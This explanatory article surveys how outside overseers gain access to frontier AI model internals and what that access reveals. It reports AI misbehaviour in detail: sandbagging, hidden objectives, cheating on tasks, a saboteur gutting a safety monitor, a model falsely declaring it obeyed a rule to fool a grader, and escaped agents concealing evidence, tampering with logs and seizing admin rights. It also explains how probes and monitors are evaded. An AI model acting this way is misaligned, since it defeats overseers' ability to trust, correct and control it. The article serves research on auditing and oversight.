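# Overseers' access to frontier model internals and the legal and technical limits on it

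## What are a model's internals, and who asks to see them?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In late 2026 they include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that develop them let customers send requests and read the replies, but keep nearly everything else private. An overseer is anyone outside the developer whose task is to check such a model, whether a testing organisation, a government body, a court or an independent researcher. Overseers often ask to see the numbers inside the model, the data used to train it, or the company's records of what it has done.

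How much access overseers should get had been a question for specialists for some years before it became a public one in 2026. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved.

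### From a question to an answer

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the task of predicting what comes after "So long and thanks for".

The model first converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. In each layer, the model mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, then transforms the result. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), an earlier draft of the book, gives the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where the vector for "it" draws on both "chicken" and "road" because "it" could still refer to either. The numbers in these intermediate vectors are the model's activations. The model computes them anew for each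 input, so a different question produces different activations. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers, which comes to about two million activations per token, counting only the vector that leaves each layer.

After the last layer the model computes one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

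p_i = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

Here u_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. In the textbook's example, "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77.

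The user sees only the sampled word. Estimating the 0.44 from outside would take many repeated requests, and after a hundred the estimate would still typically be off by several percentage points. The logits give the exact figure in one run. The difference is larger for rare outputs, because a reply that appears about once in 10,000 runs will most likely not appear in a thousand.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train them to do this using problems with checkable solutions, such as maths and logic puzzles. Models generate this chain of thought token by token, in the same loop as the answer. It is readable text, but developers often hide it from users.

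The calculation that turns one vector into the next uses a fixed set of learned numbers, called weights or parameters, which stay the same whatever the question. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published all 2.8 trillion parameters of its Kimi K3 model (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Anyone with the hardware can now run or alter that model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control. Developers guard the weights most closely because anyone who has them can compute the model's other internals.

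That includes gradients, which are used in training. The model predicts each next token of a real text, and the software computes an error, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The error is about 0.82 if that token was "all" and about 2.53 if it was "that". The gradient gives, for every weight, how the error would change if the weight went up slightly, and the software then nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the error. Overseers can apply the same mathematics to the prompt instead of the weights, to find which changes to the wording would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer.

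### What lies around the model

Developers train a model in stages. It first learns to predict text, then to follow instructions, then to match human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and finally to reason through problems. Along the way, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. An overseer with several checkpoints can work out at which stage a behaviour appeared. Many developers also keep a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

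Internals also include material that no checkpoint contains. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's list of what four outside assessors might see under agreements signed in November 2026: source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff. Apollo Research, one of the four, agreed to assess whether OpenAI's models have ever tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. Questioning the models cannot settle that, because any evidence would be in the logs of what they did.

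### Black, grey, white and outside the box

The usual vocabulary for kinds of access comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and added two of their own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Access | What the overseer gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
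| Black-box | Sends inputs, reads outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks developed on another model and carried over |
| Grey-box | A partial view of internals, such as token probabilities or some activations | Attacks that use the probabilities as a guide |
| De facto white-box | Runs any operation on the internals through an interface, but cannot copy the weights | Gradient-based attacks, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning (further training on new examples) |
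| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with freedom to fine-tune | All of the above, and copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal findings | Checks on data and methods, tests aimed at gaps in the company's own |

Outside-the-box access can be granted alone or alongside any of the other types. De facto white-box access is a form of structured access, in which a controlled interface permits certain operations while the model stays on the developer's servers. For a developer worried about theft, the main argument for this arrangement is that outsiders can use the weights without holding a copy.

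Papers apply these labels less consistently than the table suggests. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* also lists usage logs as outside-the-box, whereas *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which sorts access by the files an investigator can obtain, makes them the defining feature of grey-box access and moves training data into white-box. "Grey-box access" could therefore mean access to token probabilities or to server logs, so a reader needs the actual list of permissions.

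### Access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things an evaluator needs: depth of access to the model, information about it, and time. The information consists of the training data, the configuration in which the model runs, the company's internal evaluations, and its safety measures. They combine the three into access levels, which they intend to match the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

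Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access with minimal information, for minor updates or low-risk models. The evaluator still gets checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the chain of thought, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the ability to switch safety filters on or off, and at least 20 business days. AL2, for models with a significant jump in capability, adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities and details of how the company ran its own tests. AL3 gives full activations, gradients and logits, a breakdown of the training data, complete internal reports and more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues would reserve AL3 for step changes in capability, or for cases where the decision to release depends on the result.

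Actual access was well below this scale when they published it in January 2026. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, and they considered AL2 clearly within companies' reach. Outside evaluators had received a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which falls short of AL1.

A company can give evaluators a lot of one aspect of access and little of another, but the combination matters. An evaluator with five days will not get through a thousand pages of internal reports. Token probabilities save time, because the evaluator needs fewer samples for the same confidence. Charnock and colleagues doubt that one aspect can fully replace another. Their example is a backdoor, a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, which is very hard to find from outside the model even for someone who has the whole training set. Goyal and colleagues compared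 model access with the number of queries and the auditor's computing power, and found that more of one can partly make up for less of another, depending on the task.

### An example: does the model hide an ability?

If a model scores badly on a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, it may lack the knowledge, or it may be underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) recreated this problem with harmless subject matter. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to identify which were sandbagging. Two models did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, meant to mislead the second team.

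The investigators could use black-box access to read transcripts and vary the prompts. This mostly worked in an easy trial round but failed in the real one, because the other team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers, which look like ordinary ignorance.

The investigators also used probes, which are small models trained to detect a property, here deception, from another model's activations. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tests, but they also reacted to the decoy habits, and the team struggled to tell real signals from false ones. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one of the five models correctly and had misclassified all three honest ones as sandbaggers.

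The investigators were then allowed to fine-tune the models and given 80 more hours. Fine-tuning on a single correct worked answer from the test was enough to restore every sandbagger to full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging, and the team still got only two of the five right. An evaluator who can fine-tune may therefore learn roughly what a model can do without learning whether it was hiding that ability. For a release decision, knowing what the model can do is more urgent. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that came to underperform in some other way. The game also involved only one team of investigators and a handful of models built on Llama.

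Nobody in the game had outside-the-box access. Training records would presumably have identified the sandbagging models at once, since the other team had deliberately trained them to underperform. If a model underperformed by accident, there would be no record of such training, but an evaluator could still check how much relevant biology the training data contained, or whether an earlier checkpoint scored higher.

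### Who asks, and why companies hesitate

Most outsiders who get access are evaluators, organisations that test models or review a developer's safety claims. Some work for a fee. Tom's Guide reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator (one that works inside the company for weeks or months) and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Government institutes, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models by agreement with the developers.

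Regulators can use legal powers, and the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the AI laboratories. But a regulator who arrives after an incident usually starts with black-box access and needs the developer's cooperation to go deeper, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to produce evidence; a copyright case, for example, may depend on what the training data contained. Uninvited researchers work with open weights or with the product on sale, whose safety filters can mask what the model can do.

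Companies have several reasons to limit these people's access. Training data and methods are trade secrets, and logs may contain users' private information. Deep access could help a thief reconstruct parts of the model. Evaluators who work for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that AI companies have raised this concern about embedded staff. Supervising visitors takes employees' time and can delay a release. Some companies have also denied that deep access is needed. Google argued while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021 that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better check than reading source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. They add that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk to its secrets, since competitors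 regularly try to hire them.

The terms companies offer reflect this caution. Under OpenAI's November agreements, the company can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the team speaks to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

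## What does deeper access let an overseer find?

The value of deeper access depends on the overseer's question, because a model's answers may contain everything the overseer needs or nothing useful. Goyal and colleagues measured this by running three audits repeatedly while changing what the auditor had to work with.

In each audit they trained a probe to stand in for the auditor and varied its access, data and compute. The lowest level of access was the model's final output. Higher levels added its logits or token probabilities, then the activations of its hidden layers (the layers between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. Data was the number of queries the probe could learn from, and compute was the number of parameters in the probe, from 500 to 200,000. They trained the probe 64 times for every combination, with different random starting points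 and samples of data, and scored it on examples not used in training.

Only a researcher who has full access and knows the right answers can run this experiment. The aim is to tell real auditors, who have neither, which resources to ask for. The scores are minimums, because a better-designed probe might get more out of the same resources.

### Unfair, faked and false answers

One audit measured a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average prediction for two groups of people:

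Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for person x, and A is the person's group. If a lending model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that answer yes or no) with different gaps, and the probe estimated each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. Access to internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain all the information and the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

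Another audit looked for faked answers. For example, a lender asked about an applicant its model rejects might return the model's response for a similar applicant it accepts. To simulate this, the researchers trained 1,500 classifiers and, for each query, found the most similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They then tested whether the probe could tell honest responses from swapped ones.

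They scored it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In lie detection, AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply. Here, swapped responses take the place of lies. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 means the probe separates the two groups perfectly.

With only the yes-or-no answer, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or how many queries it had. A "yes" could belong to almost any input, so the probe would have had to learn the whole model to notice the swap. Averaged over all the data and compute settings, the logit added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input 0.05. The layer closest to the input probably keeps details that later layers discard, and an auditor needs those details to see that the response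 came from a different input. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model. The simulated developer swapped in real activations from another input, and a developer who invented activations to fit the query would be harder to catch.

The last audit tested lie detection on four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, using transcripts from Liars' Bench, a dataset that labels each reply as honest or a lie. A user asks whether a statement is true, such as "Bishkek is the name of a city", and the system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt. The table gives the average AUROC for the largest probe, trained on 3,000 transcripts.

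| Model | Reply text only | Plus token probabilities | Plus the hidden layer nearest the output | Plus five deeper layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Across all settings, the first visible hidden layer added about 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The first layer helped most when data was scarce. With the largest probe, it added about 0.20 with 100 transcripts and 0.08 with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

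### Lies of a kind the probe had not met

These scores are for new examples of the same kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues then tried the probes on other kinds without retraining them. In one, a user announces a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely says no. In another, the model deliberately picks the wrong letter in a multiple-choice test. In a third, it describes its character as the opposite of what it normally says. With every layer and 3,000 transcripts, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

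The drop was uneven. On Llama the probe scored 0.81 on false self-descriptions but 0.49 on wrong letters, which is no better than chance. Deeper access hurt on wrong letters, since a probe limited to text and token probabilities scored 0.57. For probes that used hidden layers, increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts also lowered scores on new kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028 on average.

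The probe probably learned something narrower than lying. Activations carry traces of everything earlier in the conversation, including a system prompt that tells the model to deceive, so a probe can score well by detecting that instruction even though it never receives the prompt. Better access and more data then fit it more closely to the instruction. Consistent with this, the drop on Llama was smallest for false self-descriptions, where the system prompt sometimes also tells the model to lie. An overseer worried about a deceptive frontier model doesn't know in advance what its lies would look like, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to how such a probe would perform in practice.

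### What trading queries for access means

The experiment covers a grid of combinations of query count and access level. Goyal and colleagues draw a line, called a level curve, through the combinations that reach the same quality. If many queries with little access lie on the same curve as few queries with more access, an auditor can swap one for the other.

In their lie-detection tests on Mistral, 3,000 transcripts with token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.883, and 180 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.884, so an auditor without the layer needed about 17 times as much data. On Gemma, the auditor needed about 30 times as much. On Llama and Qwen, 100 transcripts with the layer beat 3,000 without it, so more data could not make up for the missing layer within the range tested. More data also could not make up for missing access in the faked-answers audit when the auditor saw only the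 yes or no. But in a fairness audit, an auditor who is refused any access to internals loses little if the company allows plenty of queries.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain along these lines, and that rules should specify access, data and compute together. Differences between models make this difficult, because a rule that suits Gemma would be badly inadequate for auditing Qwen. The "queries" in the lie-detection task are also hard to obtain, because each is a transcript that the auditor already knows to be honest or a lie. The evidence comes from tiny classifiers and language models far smaller than the largest in use.

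### Hunting for a planted flaw

The same experiments left out weights, training data and fine-tuning. Auditing games, such as the sandbagging study described earlier, cover some of that ground.

Marks and colleagues ran a test audit in 2025 on a model with a hidden objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The training text included fabricated documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during training. Some biases were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

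*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth had only black-box access.

Later work suggests that access to the training data explains much of the human teams' success. In 2025, Bricken and colleagues replaced the teams with AI agents and gave them a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a long list of simpler features. The agents succeeded when the tool's own training data included the fabricated documents and failed otherwise, so the tool may have been largely an indirect way to search for incriminating text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer agents, those that could search only the pretraining text (the text from which a model first learns to predict words) often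 looked for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. Agents that could also search data from later training stages did worse, because they assumed the fault came from those stages and spent their time there.

In the UK AI Security Institute's game on deliberate underperformance (sandbagging), investigators had the right evidence but did not use it. The probes flagged one sandbagger, a model called Cedar, but Taylor and colleagues report that the investigators did not trust the probes enough to rely on them and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Part of the difficulty was deciding what counts as a high score, because AUROC measures only ranking and does not set a threshold. An honest model called Maple looked deceptive because the team's baseline was a small set of ordinary conversations, and it would not have looked deceptive against a larger and more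 varied set.

The investigators caught Cedar sandbagging once they could fine-tune the models. They missed Oak, which hid its ability only on a set of hacking exercises. Fine-tuning would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by 35 percentage points, but the investigators ran out of time before trying it. They also suspected Yew of sandbagging because it seemed to perform too badly for its apparent size. Yew was a small model that the other team had padded with layers that do nothing.

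Transcripts alone can be enough to identify a saboteur that doesn't hide its sabotage. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They used two harmless models and three trained to sabotage the company's work but not to conceal it. One saboteur, asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, got it running by emptying its lists of warning signs. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts per game, and a researcher with two hours to review the results identified all five models correctly. The tester's own summaries and scores had flagged only one of the three saboteurs because averaging obscured the examples of sabotage.

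Black-box testing can miss concealed behavior. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that five black-box techniques never detected a model's planted loyalty when the auditors did not know whom it served.

### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

A game with human teams produces one result, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate them. The behaviours included flattery, inventing citations and a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

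With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best results came from three black-box techniques. With a helper model generating many varied inputs, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs by feeding the model raw text with no chat format and letting it continue, 53.2% by having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and 51.6% by forcing the model to begin its reply with words the agent had chosen. These techniques don't require access to the model's activations, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them, so "black-box" access in this experiment was more than a customer may get.

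Tools that use activations did less well. On the easiest models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The worst tool, which pushes activations in an "honest" direction, brought overall success down to 22.3%. It often produced false confessions, which the agent then investigated.

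The agent also didn't always make good use of its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation without the helper, the agent never used it. With one model that cheats on programming tasks, the sparse autoencoder correctly pointed to features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect that it may narrow as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 is also a fairly small model from 2025, so the result may apply less to today's strongest investigators.

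Access to internals clearly helped on other models. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. It also found this in 15 runs using raw-text continuation with the helper.

Two other benchmarks help explain this pattern. *Pando* (2026) controls whether a model explains its behaviour truthfully, misleadingly or not at all, and gives every method the same number of queries. Black-box questioning matched or beat every white-box method when the explanations were truthful. Gradient-based methods became useful when the explanations were missing or false. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the more often a model stated its planted bias, the more often black-box auditors found it, with a correlation of 0.79.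 Access to internals should therefore matter most for models that don't reveal their behaviour in what they write. In AuditBench, however, white-box tools were least useful on the models that had been trained hardest not to reveal their behaviour. No tool there, white-box or black-box, beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group.

It is also unclear how well results from these games apply to flaws that arise by accident. Researchers usually plant a behaviour with a short burst of fine-tuning, which alters a small and fairly readable part of the model. A flaw that develops gradually throughout training may leave no such mark. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt that gains measured in auditing games carry over to natural behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues admit that nobody knows which of their models most resembles a future frontier model.

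### Can anyone read the internals correctly?

An overseer with full access to activations has millions of numbers and no dictionary. The most recent attempt to translate them for frontier models is the natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic. It has two parts, both starting as copies of the model under study. One turns a single activation vector, h, into a short passage of text. The other receives only that text and tries to rebuild the vector, producing ĥ. Training rewards both parts for a close match, and the researchers report how much of the variation in the activations survives the trip through words:

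FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic used the tool in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release in 2026. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The text readings referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. In a transcript from Mythos Preview's training, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. The readings described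 the line as a way of misleading the grader, which the model's written output did not mention.

The researchers also used the tool to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. The readings suggested this in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model's output never mentioned it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an overseer who reads only its answers would not know to discount the result. To check the readings, the researchers rewrote test questions to sound more like real requests, and the signs of recognition became less common or stayed level.

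But the readings are often wrong. Given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. False claims like this were common throughout training, which is unsurprising because the tool is rewarded for rebuilding numbers, not for telling the truth. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred across neighbouring words. A reader can check claims about the input against the input, but can't check claims about what the model suspected in the same way, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the readings as hypotheses to test by other means. The tool can also miss things. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it detected less awareness of being tested than the model had stated openly, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 words or word-pieces from each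 long response.

Even so, the tool let agents in the hidden-objective game work out, without access to the training data, that the model was exploiting known biases of reward models. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible. Agents with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text did no better than those without one. Success with the new tool depended on reading the right layer. Readings from a later layer included references to particular biases but not to the idea that connected them.

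A developer who wanted to mislead an overseer could also train a model to defeat white-box detectors. The UK game barred its model-makers from doing this, and Taylor and colleagues note that earlier research had shown such training can work. Theoretical work has also shown that a developer can plant some behaviours that nobody could find even with the full weights.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give these findings. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has argued, in a summary on a course page from MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, that reading internals will never reliably catch a deceptive AI and should be one layer of defence among several. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises a related concern about assessments of frontier models in general. It accepts that past auditing games have often gone well, but argues that models probably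 recognise tests and could plausibly underperform in some of them without anyone noticing. If so, running more tests with the same weakness adds little assurance. This is a reason to doubt evidence from internals, but also a reason to want access to them, because reading activations is one of the few ways to look for signs that a model has recognised a test without saying so.

For now, only Anthropic can do this kind of reading on its own closed models. Building a natural language autoencoder starts with a copy of the model and needs activations from a large body of text, so an outside evaluator would need white-box access and considerable computing power. Anthropic has released the training code and trained autoencoders for popular open models, which outsiders can use to test the method but not to check what the company reports about Claude.

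## What have companies let outside evaluators see?

AI companies have mainly agreed to give outside evaluators access to text: hidden reasoning, transcripts of agents at work and internal documents. None of the published terms mention a model's weights or activations. The best-documented cases involve METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR started as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to *Updates*, its list of publications.

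In the early years, a company typically gave evaluators black-box access for a few days before it released a model. Evaluators still got this kind of access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it. Developers use new models internally first, and a test in the last week before release comes too late to catch problems during that use.

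### Hidden reasoning and a version without safeguards

By June 2026 evaluators were getting more access. OpenAI let METR use the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire METR had written for an earlier project.

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the detected cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, if it left those attempts out.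 METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from this, since a company that catches and reports such incidents would probably catch worse ones. But if a later model showed fewer faults, METR could not tell whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR thought no test before release could settle this, because settling it requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

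METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says both sides understood this as a check for confidential material, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. METR could publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

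### Four companies and a silent exit

METR had obtained better publication terms for a project earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and see the models' raw chains of thought. The companies also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast capabilities were improving. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

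METR assessed whether AI agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them very hard to stop. Nobody could reach that judgement from the public products alone, because it depends on who monitors the agents inside the company and how well. METR also had evidence from an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

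METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report, which METR then wrote. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments, but no company had the right to approve the report. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval.

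Any participating company could also withdraw without the public knowing, until it approved its own information for release. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves before publication. METR flagged a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

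METR says it made these choices because it needs good working relationships with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the report is of little use to someone who wants to know which of the four is most careful. METR says it stands by its conclusions. A reader commented under the online summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

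### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in outside investigators while its own inquiry into the Hugging Face breach was still running. On 29 July 2026, sixteen days after the last significant attack, it reached an agreement with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked on contract for METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) contains their results and an unusually full account of the agreement's terms.

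The agreement limited them to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI added the question about the test. The other six resemble questions METR had published the day before in a post on how outsiders should investigate such incidents.

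The questions in that post also included whether an incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The agreement excluded all of these, as well as the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training from May onwards, or a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July, both of which OpenAI has since described at Black Hat, a security conference.

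OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited the researchers back twice, after they raised questions about how it had put the data together and noted gaps in drafts of their report.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Limit on AI reading, in tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million |

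OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the vulnerabilities used. This sample would include the attackers, but it was poor evidence of how many agents behaved differently. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had interacted with the main message board where the agents coordinated. The researchers also had a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They used the additional data to correct some of their mistakes. For example, until the third visit they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent.

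To check for missing records, the researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the researchers saw no sign that it had.

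The records were also less reliable because the agents had tampered with them. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the log at some steps showed one command while the computer ran another. The cases the researchers found were small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board, but could not rule it out.

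### What the investigators could not do

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI calls its highly persistent internal model. The investigators could not query it. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody could change an agent's instructions and see whether it still joined the attack. Such an experiment is the most direct way to find out whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The agreement also left that question out, which likewise kept the investigators from answering it.

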